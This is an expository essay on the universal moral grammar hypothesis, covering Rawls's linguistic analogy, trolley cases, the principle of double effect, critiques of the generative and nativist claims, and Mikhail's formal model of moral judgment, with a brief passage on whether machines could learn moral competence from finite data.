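# Universal moral grammar and the claim that moral competence generalizes from finite data

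## What universal moral grammar claims

Universal moral grammar is the hypothesis that all humans share an innate basis for acquiring an unconscious system of moral principles. The name comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky argued that children can learn any human language because they are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints on what a language can be. From the late 1990s, the philosopher Susan Dwyer, the legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser developed a moral counterpart, starting from a short comparison between morality and grammar by the political philosopher John Rawls.

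The hypothesis tries to explain how people routinely judge acts they have never encountered before, usually at once and often without being able to say why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an extreme example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He told people about a brother and sister who have sex after taking extraordinary precautions against pregnancy. Participants condemned the pair and cited the risk of a child with birth defects. When Haidt's team reminded them of the precautions, they still condemned the act and said that they didn't know why it was wrong, it just was. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

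The hypothesis is about quick moral verdicts, but people reach many moral judgments by reasoning. Hauser, Young and Cushman give the example of stem cell research in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (2008). Most people have no ready intuition about it because they don't know the details, and they want to hear who gains and who suffers before they form an opinion.

### Bystander and Footbridge

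The standard examples are two trolley cases, which descend from thought experiments by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Bystander, as Hauser and his co-authors worded it for an online survey, a woman named Denise is riding on a trolley. The driver has just shouted that the brakes have failed, and has then fainted. There are five people on the track ahead, and the banks are too steep for them to get off in time. A side track leads off to the right and Denise can turn the trolley onto it, but one person is on that track. She can turn the trolley, killing the one, or refrain and let the five die. (In the more usual telling she stands at a switch beside the line, hence the name.)

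In Footbridge, a man named Frank is standing on a bridge over the tracks. He sees an out-of-control trolley approaching five people who, again, cannot get away. Frank knows that only a very heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the only one available is a large man with a backpack who is also watching from the bridge. Frank can push the man onto the track, killing him, or refrain and let the five die.

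Most people say that Denise may turn the trolley but Frank may not shove the man. The obvious rules do not give both answers. "Killing is wrong" forbids both acts, and "save as many lives as possible" allows both, since each act kills one person and saves five.

The principle of double effect, an old idea from Catholic moral theology, does separate the cases. It holds that a harm that would be wrong as a means may be permissible as a foreseen side effect, provided the act aims at a good end, the good outweighs the harm, and no better option exists. Denise's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. Frank's plan needs the man's body to stop the trolley, so the harm to him is a means. Yet few of the people who give the usual two answers cite anything like this principle when researchers ask for their reasons, so if it produces their verdicts,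 it does so without their knowledge.

Whether it does is unclear. Frank also touches his victim, and he endangers a man the trolley did not threaten by pushing him into its path, whereas Denise diverts an existing danger. Any of these differences could explain why people judge the cases differently, and two cases are too few to tell them apart.

### What the analogy takes from Chomsky

A grammar, in Chomsky's sense, is a finite system of rules that speakers know unconsciously and that determines which of an unlimited number of word strings are sentences of their language. He proposes such a system to explain how speakers judge sentences. Every English speaker hears that "Romeo loves Juliet" is a good sentence and that "Him loves her" is not, though very few can say why. Speakers also recognise "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, even though it means nothing and was new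 when Chomsky wrote it, so they cannot be relying on memory of that sentence or on its making sense.

Hauser and colleagues call such knowledge operative, in contrast to knowledge that a person can put into words. They compare it to the knowledge a baseball player uses when he runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball. He may have learned in school that the ball travels in a parabola, but that doesn't help him on the field, and he cannot report what his brain computes. In morality, operative principles actually produce a judgment, while express principles are the ones a person cites to justify it. A moral grammar is the finite set of concepts, rules and principles that a person unconsciously uses to judge acts. The proposal to study moral judgment this way is called the linguistic analogy.

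Dumbfounding seems to show only that some moral intuitions do not come from reasoning from known principles. The lecture notes *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?* make this point in rejecting dumbfounding as evidence for the linguistic analogy. Dwyer (2009), in *Moral dumbfounding and the linguistic analogy*, argued roughly that it does support the analogy, since speakers are equally unable to explain what is wrong with "Him loves her". But someone who cannot explain a moral verdict may be applying rules she can't see, reporting disgust, or repeating what everyone around her has always said.

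Chomsky also separated competence, the knowledge a speaker has of her language, from performance, her use of that knowledge under limits of attention, memory, mood and setting. A tired speaker who loses the thread of a sentence still knows English. Likewise, what people say about a moral dilemma, or would do if they were really standing on the bridge, may differ from what their moral grammar yields. Some such allowance is reasonable, but theorists may be tempted to use it to dismiss any awkward verdict as performance. Dwyer goes a long way in this direction in the same paper, concluding that the judgments at the centre of most work in moral psychology are not proper targets of scientific study at all. A defender who takes that position needs an independent test of which judgments do count.

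In linguistics, an account of a speaker's grammar has descriptive adequacy if it captures the knowledge behind her judgments, so that those judgments follow from it. A theory has explanatory adequacy if it also explains how a child could arrive at that grammar from what she hears. For morality, descriptive adequacy would mean finding principles from which people's verdicts on Bystander, Footbridge and many other cases follow. Explanatory adequacy would also require showing how children come to have those principles. Finding the principles would not settle how children acquire them, and the question of innateness arises in explaining that acquisition.

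Chomsky's answer to the explanatory problem in language was universal grammar. English speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they never shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". According to Hauser and colleagues, children don't make this mistake even though no one teaches them to avoid it, because they start with a principle that rules it out. Other features vary between languages within narrow limits, such as whether the verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. In the version of the theory known as principles and parameters, children have these options from birth, and experience only selects one. An innate principle makes learning easier by excluding some languages altogether, so the theory is wrong if linguists find a language of the excluded kind.

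The moral version would have universal principles, and parameters through which each culture sets the exceptions. Every society forbids killing in general but allows some killings, and societies differ a good deal in which ones they allow. Hauser and colleagues mention honour killing after adultery, a duty that has fallen on the wife's relatives in some societies and on the husband in the old American South. This could be described as a shared rule with a local setting, but they offer no list of moral parameters and their values. They ask whether there are any, and add that the analogy does not depend on this particular version of Chomsky's theory. Until someone supplies the list, the moral hypothesis excludes much less than the linguistic one and is harder to refute.

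### From Rawls to Hauser

Comparisons between morality and grammar go back at least to Adam Smith. The modern one is a single paragraph in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first edition 1971). Rawls begins by saying that anyone who grows up normally acquires a skill in judging things just and unjust. He calls the skill extraordinarily complex and points to "the potentially infinite number and variety of judgments that we are prepared to make". Describing the skill therefore requires a set of principles that, together with a person's beliefs and knowledge of the circumstances, lead to the judgments she makes, rather than a list of those judgments.

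Rawls then presumes that moral theory is in a similar position to linguistics, where describing our sense of what is grammatical means finding principles that draw the same distinctions as a native speaker. This is known to require theoretical constructions well beyond the rules that speakers can state. He writes that there is no reason to assume that familiar common-sense precepts can capture our sense of justice, or that it derives from "the more obvious learning principles". His footnote cites the opening pages of Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*.

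Rawls also draws something close to the distinction between competence and performance. He takes as evidence what he calls considered judgments, those most likely to reflect our moral capacities without distortion. He excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

In two respects, though, Rawls's account supports universal moral grammar less than his successors sometimes suggest. First, he sets aside the question of whether different people's considered judgments rest on the same principles. He assumes that the principles are roughly the same or divide along a few traditional lines, and says that characterising even one educated person's sense of justice would be a good beginning. Second, he expects people to change their judgments. Someone who finds an account of her own sense of justice attractive may revise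 some judgments to fit it, and the account that matters for Rawls is the one that fits after this process, in what he calls reflective equilibrium. Grammar has no counterpart to this. Hauser and colleagues concede that a person who learns which moral principles she has been using can start to apply them deliberately, or perhaps decide against them, whereas knowing syntax does not change how even distinguished linguists speak.

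Few researchers took up the comparison for a generation. Psychologists in the tradition of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg studied the reasons that children and adults gave for their moral opinions, which on the linguistic analogy is like studying syntax by asking speakers to explain it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested the parallel with linguistics in 1977 and returned to it in a collection of essays in 2000. Dwyer argued in a 1999 paper that the commands and scoldings children hear are too limited to account for the moral competence they acquire. Mikhail wrote his 2000 doctoral thesis at Cornell on Rawls's analogy. Hauser brought the idea to a general audience with his 2006 book *Moral Minds*.

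These authors do not hold quite the same view. Harman is a well-known moral relativist, which shows that one can take the analogy seriously without expecting all mature moralities to agree. Mikhail wants an exact description and takes the law as his model. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007), which set out the programme for cognitive scientists, treats ordinary people as intuitive lawyers who classify acts in roughly the terms of a criminal code. Mikhail asks first what problem the mind has to solve in judging an act, and only later how the brain solves it. His assumptions are "mentalist, modular and nativist", meaning that moral judgment depends on mental representations and is handled by a dedicated system that is partly inborn. He writes that none of the evidence is conclusive, but that together it gives "at least modest support" to a moral faculty that resembles the language faculty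 in some respects.

Hauser, who comes from biology, makes the boldest claims. In *The Seeds of Humanity*, his Tanner Lectures at Princeton, Hauser (2008) calls the variation between human cultures superficial, and even an illusion. He compares it to variation in the beaks of Galapagos finches. Biologists have produced a large, broad beak in a chick by adding one bone-growth protein to the embryo, and the beak develops smoothly, as though the embryo already had the means to build it. Hauser thinks cultures work similarly, each selecting its moral norms from options that biology has already supplied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the whole programme more mildly, as a hybrid in which innate constraints limit the possible moralities and culture selects a local one from among them. Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser (2010), in *The Linguistic Analogy*, later stated the aim more modestly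 too, as the hypothesis that careful attention to ordinary moral judgments will reveal a small set of implicit rules and structures behind them.

### Strong and weak versions

Hauser, Young and Cushman distinguish a strong and a weak version of the comparison between morality and language. On the strong version, the two are "similar in a deep sense". People have a set of inborn, inaccessible principles for building a possible moral system, and researchers should expect a moral counterpart to most of what linguists have found, including a device for acquiring a morality and some separation between the moral faculty and the rest of the mind. On the weak version, the likeness may be slight, but the comparison is useful because it suggests good questions that other approaches have neglected. The main one is how people analyse an act into causes, intentions and consequences before they judge it.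 Hauser, Young and Cushman claim only that their own findings support the analogy "in a weak sense".

Confusingly, they use the same two words for a dispute about the order of events in the mind. They describe four models of moral judgment. In the one they name after Kant, a person perceives an event, reasons about it and then judges. In the one they name after Hume, which is Haidt's view, an emotion causes the judgment and reasoning follows to justify it. In a mixed model, emotion and reasoning both contribute to the judgment. In the model they name after Rawls, an unconscious analysis of the action comes before everything else. The weak form of this last model is only the claim that such an analysis takes place and then triggers emotion or reasoning, which may determine the judgment. They presume that everyone would accept this much, which seems right, since a person can't be angry at a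 shove without first registering that someone shoved someone.

In the strong form of universal moral grammar, the analysis alone produces the verdict, and emotion comes afterwards as part of performance. This leads to the risky prediction that a person whose emotional circuits were switched off would still make normal moral judgments, and only her conduct would suffer. According to Hauser and colleagues, the Kantian and mixed models predict that both would be impaired. Some patients with brain damage come close enough to this condition for researchers to test the prediction.

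The dispute over whether moral grammar is innate is separate from the dispute over whether it produces judgments without the help of feeling. Humans might have an innate, universal moral grammar whose output reaches consciousness only through a feeling. It is also possible that the unconscious analysis of actions produces judgments without any feeling but is entirely learned.

### Three claims in one

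In *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, a philosophy thesis critical of universal moral grammar, Martin describes the hypothesis as proposing an innate, domain-specific moral faculty that is best understood by close analogy with nativist linguistics. This is a fair summary, but it combines at least three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The generative claim is that a finite set of principles generates a person's moral judgments. Since any finite brain judges by finite means, this has content only if the principles work on separable elements that can recombine, such as agent, intention, act, victim and outcome. Hauser and colleagues compare "Mother gratuitously hits 3-year-old son" with a sentence in which the son hits the mother. The elements are the same in both, but the verdict changes because the agent and victim have switched places. The rival view would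 be that people judge a new act by its overall resemblance to acts they remember.

The nativist claim is that these principles are partly innate and specific to morality. An ability can be innate without being specific to morality. Infants might, for example, be born with a general ability to track goals and causes. Hauser and colleagues illustrate the distinction with memory. People must briefly remember an act to judge it, but they also use memory to play tennis and find their way home, so memory supports the moral faculty without being part of it.

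According to universal moral grammar, all humans share a system officially defined as the basis for acquiring a morality. Two adults could start with the same basis and develop different moral grammars, just as Korean and French speakers develop different linguistic grammars from a shared starting point. Surveys comparing moral verdicts across countries therefore provide direct evidence about mature moral principles but only indirect evidence about the starting point.

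A competence can be generative without being innate or universal. A child who has learned to add in columns can add two numbers that no one has ever added before, because a few rules cover an unlimited number of sums. But a teacher taught her the method, and many societies have managed without it. Moral rules could also be universal without being innate. People everywhere face the same dangers from one another, and they might arrive at similar prohibitions for that reason alone.

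Mikhail's own presentation respects part of this division. He rests the programme on two arguments. He uses the argument for moral grammar to conclude that the mind contains a complex and "possibly domain-specific" set of rules, and a separate argument, from the poverty of the moral stimulus, to conclude that some of the knowledge is innate because experience could not have supplied it. Since the first conclusion is only that the rules are "possibly" domain-specific, someone can accept the whole argument for moral grammar and remain an empiricist, that is, hold that general learning from experience is enough.

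The claim that moral competence generalizes from finite data often accompanies the universal moral grammar hypothesis. It means that a person who encounters a limited number of acts and verdicts while growing up can later judge any number of new ones. To do this, she needs a finite system that applies beyond the cases she learned from, which is the generative claim. This doesn't imply anything about how much of the system was present at birth or whether other people have the same one.

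The usual argument is roughly that because children acquire moral competence from a modest amount of experience, a machine could acquire it from a finite set of human judgments. Whether this follows depends on the nativist claim that children already have part of the moral system. If they instead manage with general learning alone, they show that experience of that kind and quantity is enough for a general learner, though a machine might still be the wrong sort of general learner. If the nativist claim is true, their success is very little evidence about a machine that starts without that part of the system, and the poverty of the stimulus becomes a reason to expect that the machine will fit the examples but get new cases wrong.

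That expectation is not a proof either. A model trained on human text has vastly more evidence than a child does, most of it written by adults who already have moral competence and who argue about hard cases at length. Even if the nativist claim is true of children, that text might contain enough evidence for a learner with no innate moral knowledge to recover the moral system.

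## The argument from judging cases never met before

Mikhail's argument for moral grammar starts from the fact that people can judge acts they have never come across. *Universal moral grammar* states it only briefly. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can judge an indefinitely large number of acts, most of which are new to them.
2. Their verdicts are systematic. Someone who can judge a mother hitting her son can also judge the reverse, and small changes to a case shift the verdict in regular ways.
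3. Memory is finite, so nobody can have stored a verdict for every possible act.
4. The mind must therefore hold a finite set of rules that generate verdicts from the features of an act.

Hauser and colleagues reason in the same way. Actions combine into longer actions and events without limit, so a theory that tied a separate verdict to each would be "burdensome and incomplete". On their account, people have a principle with blanks for the agent, the act, the victim and so on, and fill them in for each new case. Nobody needs to remember separately that John may not attack Fred.

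Mikhail has continued to make this argument. *Moral Intuitions and Moral Nativism* (2020), his chapter for an Oxford handbook, presents it as support for moral nativism, although none of its four steps is about where the rules come from.

### Ten features and 1,024 kinds of case

Suppose that only ten yes-or-no features matter to a moral verdict, such as whether the agent meant harm, whether the victim consented, and whether the agent had promised anything. Each feature doubles the number of possible combinations, so someone who judged cases by looking them up in a list would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries.

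Alternatively, she could give each feature a weight, positive if it counts against an act and negative if it counts in favour. She adds up the weights of the features that are present and calls the act wrong if the total is above some threshold t. That is, the act is wrong if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ > t, where each w is a weight and each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With eleven numbers, ten weights and a threshold, she can judge all 1,024 kinds of act, including those she has never met.

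Finite memory is a weaker premise here than it seems. According to Hauser and colleagues, the average high school graduate knows about 50,000 words, so a list of 1,024 verdicts would fit in memory without much trouble. The list would need over a million entries for twenty features and over a billion for thirty, and its length would have no upper limit once acts can contain other acts, such as bribing a guard to threaten a witness. But the bigger problem is filling in the list. Even a person with unlimited memory could enter only verdicts she had already heard or reached, so her list would not cover the remaining cases. The eleven numbers do cover them, on the assumption that a feature counts for as much in a new case as in the old ones.

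Finite devices other than a weighted rule would also work. She could remember fifty cases and their verdicts, and give each new case the verdict of the remembered case that shares the most features with it. Ties aside, this also covers all 1,024 kinds, and it contains nothing that Mikhail would call a principle. So the fourth step doesn't follow from finite memory and an unlimited range of cases, which imply only that people have some finite procedure for going beyond the cases they know.

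The argument also depends on the premise that verdicts are systematic. If changing one detail reverses the verdict in many otherwise different stories, a rule about that detail explains the verdicts better than overall resemblance to earlier cases, since one feature out of ten would have little effect on resemblance. Experiments have to establish whether verdicts follow this pattern, because it can't be inferred from the fact that memory is finite.

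### When features do not simply add

The weighted rule assumes that each feature makes the same contribution in every case. The philosopher Shelly Kagan criticized this assumption in 1988, along with a common way of arguing in ethics that relies on it. Philosophers who argue this way compare two cases that differ in one feature and conclude from their verdicts whether that feature matters in general.

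Hauser and colleagues retell a well-known example from James Rachels in which a greedy uncle wants his nephew dead so that he can inherit. In one version he drowns the boy in the bathtub; in the other he finds him drowning and lets him die. The uncle seems equally bad in both. Rachels used such a pair to argue that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, but this follows only if a feature that makes no difference in one case makes none in any other. Kagan argues that the same feature might matter a great deal when combined with other features. Similarly, self-defence seems to cancel much of the weight that killing normally has, rather than adding a consideration on the other side.

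A rule needs more numbers if its features interact. In the ten-feature example, the features form 45 pairs, so a rule with an extra weight for each pair needs 56 numbers. Adding a weight for each of the 120 triples brings the total to 176. If every combination of features can have its own weight, the rule needs 1,024 numbers and is no shorter than the list. Kagan's objection therefore refutes simple addition but not the generative claim. A moral grammar can contain many interactions, provided that they follow some pattern and are far fewer than all the possible combinations.

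Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, goes further. He holds that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, and that moral thought doesn't depend on general principles at all. In one of his examples, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you. But if you had stolen it from the library, I have no such reason.

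No set of weights fits a slightly extended version of the example. Suppose it is wrong to return a stolen book to the thief who lent it. This case has two features, handing the book to the lender (weight h) and the lender's having stolen it (weight s).

| | The lender owns the book | The lender stole the book |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it from the lender | wrong | fine |
| Hand it to the lender | fine | wrong |

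Keeping an owner's book is wrong but involves neither feature, so its total is zero and the threshold t must be below zero. Handing a book to its owner is fine, so h is at most t, and keeping a stolen book from the thief is fine, so s is at most t. Then h + s is at most 2t, which is lower than t because t is negative. The rule therefore wrongly permits handing the stolen book to the thief.

Yet one simple rule, that things should go back to their owners, gives the right answer in all four cases. The features on the scale did not include ownership, and the reversal disappears once it is added, so the example refutes only that particular choice of features.

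A particularist can reply that the improved rule will have exceptions too. Plato gives one in the *Republic*, where a man lends his friend a weapon, goes mad and then asks for it back. That exception may have its own exceptions, and if they never run out, no finite set of principles will capture them all. But people immediately recognise the problem with arming a madman, and their brains are finite, so something finite produces the verdict. It may be too long and messy to count as a principle, which would still be a problem for Hauser and colleagues, who want rules that a scientist could state. Dancy could be right that nobody will write down a usable set of moral principles, even if a finite mechanism produces every verdict.

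### Is the productivity moral?

Language can describe an unlimited number of acts, and people can perceive and imagine acts they have never encountered before. Their ability to judge an unlimited number of new cases might come entirely from these capacities, with morality adding only a simple reaction at the end.

Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob raised a doubt of this kind in their 2007 critique of universal moral grammar. They asked whether moral judgment has a hierarchical, grammar-like structure, and concluded that the formal concepts of grammar are of limited use in studying it. Dwyer and Hauser replied in 2008, accusing them in the paper's title of throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub. The complaint has some merit, because unconscious moral rules could exist without being structured like a grammar, though the comparison with language would then explain very little.

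The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes the objection more specific in *Resisting the Linguistic Analogy* (2008), a commentary on the essay by Hauser, Young and Cushman. He agrees that people need a combinatorial system to classify actions, but says they also use it for nonmoral judgments, such as whether someone did something on purpose. He argues that psychopaths can recognise that one person is intentionally hurting another, although they seem to have trouble understanding moral rules. In his view, the only specifically moral part of the rule that killing is wrong is the attitude of wrongness. He takes this attitude to be a sentiment, a standing disposition to feel angry at others who kill and guilty if one kills. He also points out that vision and motor control have the general properties that Hauser and colleagues pick out in language, so one could just as well speak of a vision analogy.

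Hauser comes close to conceding this last point in his Tanner Lectures, where he treats language as one of many systems with an unlimited range of outputs. He lists moral rules with musical scores and technological devices as things that vary enormously within constraints. If he is right, such a range is too common in human life to reveal much about morality in particular.

Prinz explains judgments of new cases by simple injunctions that people can easily put into words, such as that killing someone intentionally is horrible and that letting someone die is pretty bad. Each is tied to a sentiment of a certain strength. When two of them conflict in a dilemma, the judgment depends on how closely the act resembles a typical killing or a typical rescue, and on how vividly the story presents it. He counts shoving a man off a bridge as a typical killing, but not turning a trolley.

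Prinz calls his explanations "sketchy and tentative", and they are rather easy to adjust. He explains a small difference between two trolley cases by suggesting that one victim draws more attention because the story introduces him in twenty words and the other in ten. This suggestion is at least testable, as is his prediction that moral judgments weaken as an act moves away from the prototype.

Hauser and colleagues reply that Prinz misread them. They agree that general systems supply representations of actions, intentions, causes and outcomes, but hold that the moral faculty combines these "in a productive fashion" to reach a verdict. They add that a sentiment must have some basis for responding to one act and not another, and they call this basis the moral faculty. However, they admit that they cannot tell whether the distinctions they have found, such as people's tendency to judge harmful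 actions more harshly than harmful omissions, belong to the moral faculty or to the general systems. They propose testing this by looking for the same distinctions in nonmoral judgments.

The reply does little to answer the objection. Anyone who knows English can sort an unlimited number of sentences by whether they mention a dog, but this doesn't require a special grammar for dogs, because English supplies all the variety and the sorting rule is trivial. Much the same is true of the moral faculty if it receives a finished description of an act, including which harms were means and which were side effects, and only has to check whether any harm was used as a means.

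Morality would have its own productivity if moral concepts combined with one another, and sometimes they seem to. For example, it is wrong to punish someone for refusing to do something wrong. A promise to do something wrong may not be binding, and blaming someone for breaking such a promise may be unfair. Each of these judgments contains another moral judgment, and there is no obvious limit to how many could be nested this way. Prinz allows that concepts such as "wrong" may turn out to have a combinatorial structure. Judgments of this kind would be better evidence for a distinctively moral grammar than the number of possible acts.

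Both sides in this exchange assume that people describe an act in neutral terms before they evaluate it. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral judgments may partly influence judgments about intention, and vice versa. If people decide whether a man meant to do harm partly by how bad they think the harm was, the description that reaches the moral faculty already contains a moral judgment.

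The legal philosopher Matthias Mahlmann (2023) gives a more recent defence of principles specific to morality in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*. He stresses how selective moral judgment is. A tree that drops an apple into a hungry person's hands has not acted virtuously. Laying a pen gracefully on a desk is open to aesthetic judgment but, in normal circumstances, not to moral judgment. Kicking a ball is morally very different from kicking a dog. Roughly, moral evaluation requires an agent who can control what she does and someone whose well-being is affected. This is a fair reason to think that morality has its own conditions for when it applies, but those conditions don't determine how people judge the cases that meet them.

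### From rules that fit to rules in the mind

Even if some set of rules reproduced people's verdicts perfectly, the mind might not contain those rules. The philosopher Ron Mallon develops this objection in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy Inside and Out* (2008), another commentary in the same volume. He separates the external project of finding principles that imply people's verdicts from the internal project of finding the mechanisms that produce those verdicts.

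In an example Mallon borrows from Shaun Nichols, one mental system might compare costs and benefits while another reacts to intended harm. Together they would yield verdicts that fit the principle of double effect, although neither contains it. Mallon argues that widespread agreement on dilemmas therefore cannot show whether one mental faculty is responsible or "several, hundreds, or thousands". He accepts that the underlying capacities might still be innate and universal.

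He also thinks Rawls was pursuing the external project. Just after the lines that defenders of the analogy like to quote, Rawls says that a correct account of moral capacities may eventually require fairly sophisticated mathematics, and he mentions the original position, his imaginary situation in which people choose principles of justice. Presumably Rawls did not believe that people unconsciously run through this choice whenever they judge something unfair.

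Someone describing morality from the outside and someone describing the mechanism behind moral judgments may even disagree about which judgments count as data. Some experiments have found that people in trolley cases favour relatives and friends over strangers. Suppose this is because evolution has given people a mechanism that treats a death as worse the more closely the victim is related to them. The first person may dismiss this as bias, much as Rawls excludes judgments distorted by self-interest, but the second has to include it. Hauser and colleagues say that they are looking for principles in the head, that descriptive principles are only a first step, and that they have no view yet on whether such biases belong to moral competence or to performance. The argument for moral grammar therefore establishes less than its conclusion claims. It supports the existence of a finite mechanism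 whose verdicts rules can describe, but showing that the mechanism works by representing those rules requires a different sort of evidence.

Some critics reject the internal project outright because they think the idea of following a rule unconsciously makes no sense. Mahlmann traces this objection to Wittgenstein's concept of a rule. The objection seems too strong, since it would apply equally to unconscious knowledge of grammar.

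### Verdicts from imagined agreement

In a café queue, a woman walks to the front to ask for a spoon, and a man walks to the front to order lunch for his whole office. Both break the rule about waiting one's turn, but probably few people would mind the woman. It is unlikely that anyone has learned an exception for spoons. A simple explanation is that the people waiting can imagine agreeing to let her through but not him, since her request delays them by only a few seconds and any of them might need a spoon tomorrow.

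Levine, Chater and colleagues build a general theory of moral judgment on this idea in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would bargain until they reached an agreement that benefited them all. This is usually impractical, so people take shortcuts. They simulate the negotiation in their heads, and they settle on standards they can reuse, such as "Wait your turn." When circumstances change or a standard fits badly, people can in effect renegotiate it, which is how the theory explains why they override rules and how they handle cases they have never seen.

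The theory's mathematical core is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of what two rational bargainers will agree on. They choose the arrangement that maximises the product of their gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where each u is what a person gets from the deal and each d is what that person would have without it. Levine and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one player and $2 to the other. If the first player gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is highest when x is 5. The players then receive $5 and $10. Giving all ten tokens to the second player would produce a larger total, $20 instead of $15, but the first player would have no reason to accept. Levine and colleagues think the equal split of tokens is probably closer to ordinary intuitions about fairness.

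Imagined bargaining is a rival to moral grammar but is compatible with the generative claim, because it is also a finite procedure that applies to unlimited cases. It works mainly with general abilities, such as predicting what other people want, and can take account of anything the parties care about, whereas a moral grammar has to work with a fixed stock of moral elements.

Explaining moral judgments by what people would agree to also has difficulties. People with nothing to offer have no bargaining power, yet, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge, many people feel that those with nothing to offer are still owed basic rights. The explanation may also be circular. Someone who imagines what the others in the queue would agree to may be imagining what it would be reasonable for them to accept, in which case she is using one moral judgment to produce another. Levine and colleagues do not claim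 to explain every part of moral thought.

Experiments confirm that people don't simply apply rules as written. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues ran six studies with 2,541 participants on cases where a rule's literal meaning conflicts with deeper values. (The usual example in legal philosophy is an ambulance entering a park whose sign forbids vehicles.) Participants' moral opinions, both of the rule's value and of the character of the person being judged, affected how they applied the rule and led some of them to decide against its literal meaning.

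The influence of the rule's value is roughly what we would expect from imagined agreement, because the parties would have little reason to insist on a rule where it does no good. The influence of character is harder to explain this way, since people settling a rule for everyone wouldn't normally make its exceptions depend on who is nice. But Flanagan and colleagues were studying how people apply rules, not testing imagined agreement.

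### Whether ethics can be codified

Philosophers who ask whether ethics can be codified want to know whether a finite set of principles determines what is right in every case. A correct moral grammar would show only that human verdicts follow finite principles. Many philosophers would say that this has no bearing on whether ethics can be codified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one argument for that view, which relies on the traditional distinction between what is and what ought to be.

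Hauser and colleagues treat one widespread intuition as a possible mistake. They describe the American Medical Association's policy as allowing a doctor to withdraw life support from a terminally ill patient but not to give a lethal overdose. They attribute the policy's appeal to an evolved bias that makes harmful actions seem worse than harmful omissions, and note that many doctors find the distinction meaningless. If this distinction belongs to the moral grammar, then one of the grammar's principles could be producing mistaken moral judgments. A linguist can't say the same of a speaker's grammar, because the only standard of correctness for a sentence is the language of the people who speak it.

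The gap is narrower for a philosopher who already thinks that moral theory should answer to people's convictions, because findings about considered judgments then count as evidence about ethics. *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy* (Schwind, 2017) starts from W. D. Ross's view that moral theory should reflect the convictions of mature moral agents. It compares Mikhail's research with claims implicit in Ross's theory and concludes that the results at least partly vindicate the theory. Even so, Ross's theory would be an odd route to codification. He thought that there were several basic duties and that no general rule settles every conflict between them, but a grammar that always delivered a verdict would have to rank those duties in each conflict.

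Other cases need new concepts. A rule defined over ten features gives no guidance when an eleventh matters. Mahlmann argues that political struggles over justice were mainly about who counts as an equal and by what criterion, such as noble birth or simply being human, while the opposing sides all accepted that equals deserve equal treatment. If he is right, the principle could be universal, and a slave-owner and an abolitionist could still reach opposite verdicts when applying it.

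A defender of moral grammar could compare new concepts to new words, which enter a language all the time without changing its syntax. The comparison works for some concepts, such as computer fraud, which people easily fit under theft and deception, but it works less well for brain death. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors had to know whether removing that heart for a transplant would kill the patient. A rule against killing can't settle this, because people can apply it only after deciding whether the patient is still alive.

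## Mikhail's formal model of a moral judgment

Mikhail's model is an attempt to write out a step-by-step procedure that turns a story like Bystander into a verdict. Conversion rules first turn the words of the story into a structural description, which represents an act as a tree of means, ends and side effects. Deontic rules then use this description to classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. *Universal moral grammar* sketched the model in 2007. Mikhail (2011) worked it out at length in *Elements of moral cognition*, mainly in the chapter *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*.

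The chapter opens with a critic's complaint that Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysic of Morals* contained only a new formula and no new principle of morality. Kant replied that nobody should want to invent a new principle, as if the world had never known what duty was, and that mathematicians know the value of a good formula. Mikhail seeks a formula in this sense, and he took its main rules from the common law and Catholic moral theology.

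### The deontic rules

The prohibition of intentional battery forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful or offensive contact with another person without that person's consent. In law, an unwanted touch can be enough, and the contact needn't be with the agent's own body, so someone who steers a train into a man commits battery against him. Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, quotes the book's definition, under which consent can be express, implied or hypothetical. Hypothetical consent presumably covers cases like a surgeon operating on an unconscious patient.

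Because battery can be committed knowingly, Denise commits it in Bystander if she turns the train. She knows the train will hit the man on the side track, even if she wishes he weren't there. The book defines homicide roughly as an act that causes a person's death, and an agent can also commit it either purposely or only knowingly. When an agent brings about one thing by doing another, Mikhail calls the relation I-generation if she intends the result and K-generation if she merely knows that it will follow.

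So far, both Denise and Frank have done something forbidden. Only Denise has a justification, which comes from the principle of double effect. Mikhail gives the principle four conditions. An act that would otherwise be forbidden, such as a battery, and that has both good and bad effects is permissible if

1. the agent does not directly intend the forbidden act itself;
2. she directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones;
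3. the good effects outweigh the bad ones;
4. no morally preferable alternative is available.

To intend something directly is to want it either as an end or as a means to an end.

The book adds what Mikhail calls the principle of natural liberty: whatever is not forbidden is permissible. Without it, the rules would not settle whether whistling or tying one's shoes is permissible. It also lets him define permissible and obligatory acts in terms of forbidden ones. If F(A) means that act A is forbidden, then A is permissible when F(A) is false and obligatory when F(not-A) is true, meaning that not doing A is forbidden. The model therefore needs only a list of prohibitions and the justifications that can defeat them. The principle is a substantive choice, because a stricter code could treat every act as forbidden until some rule allowed it and be just as finite and consistent.

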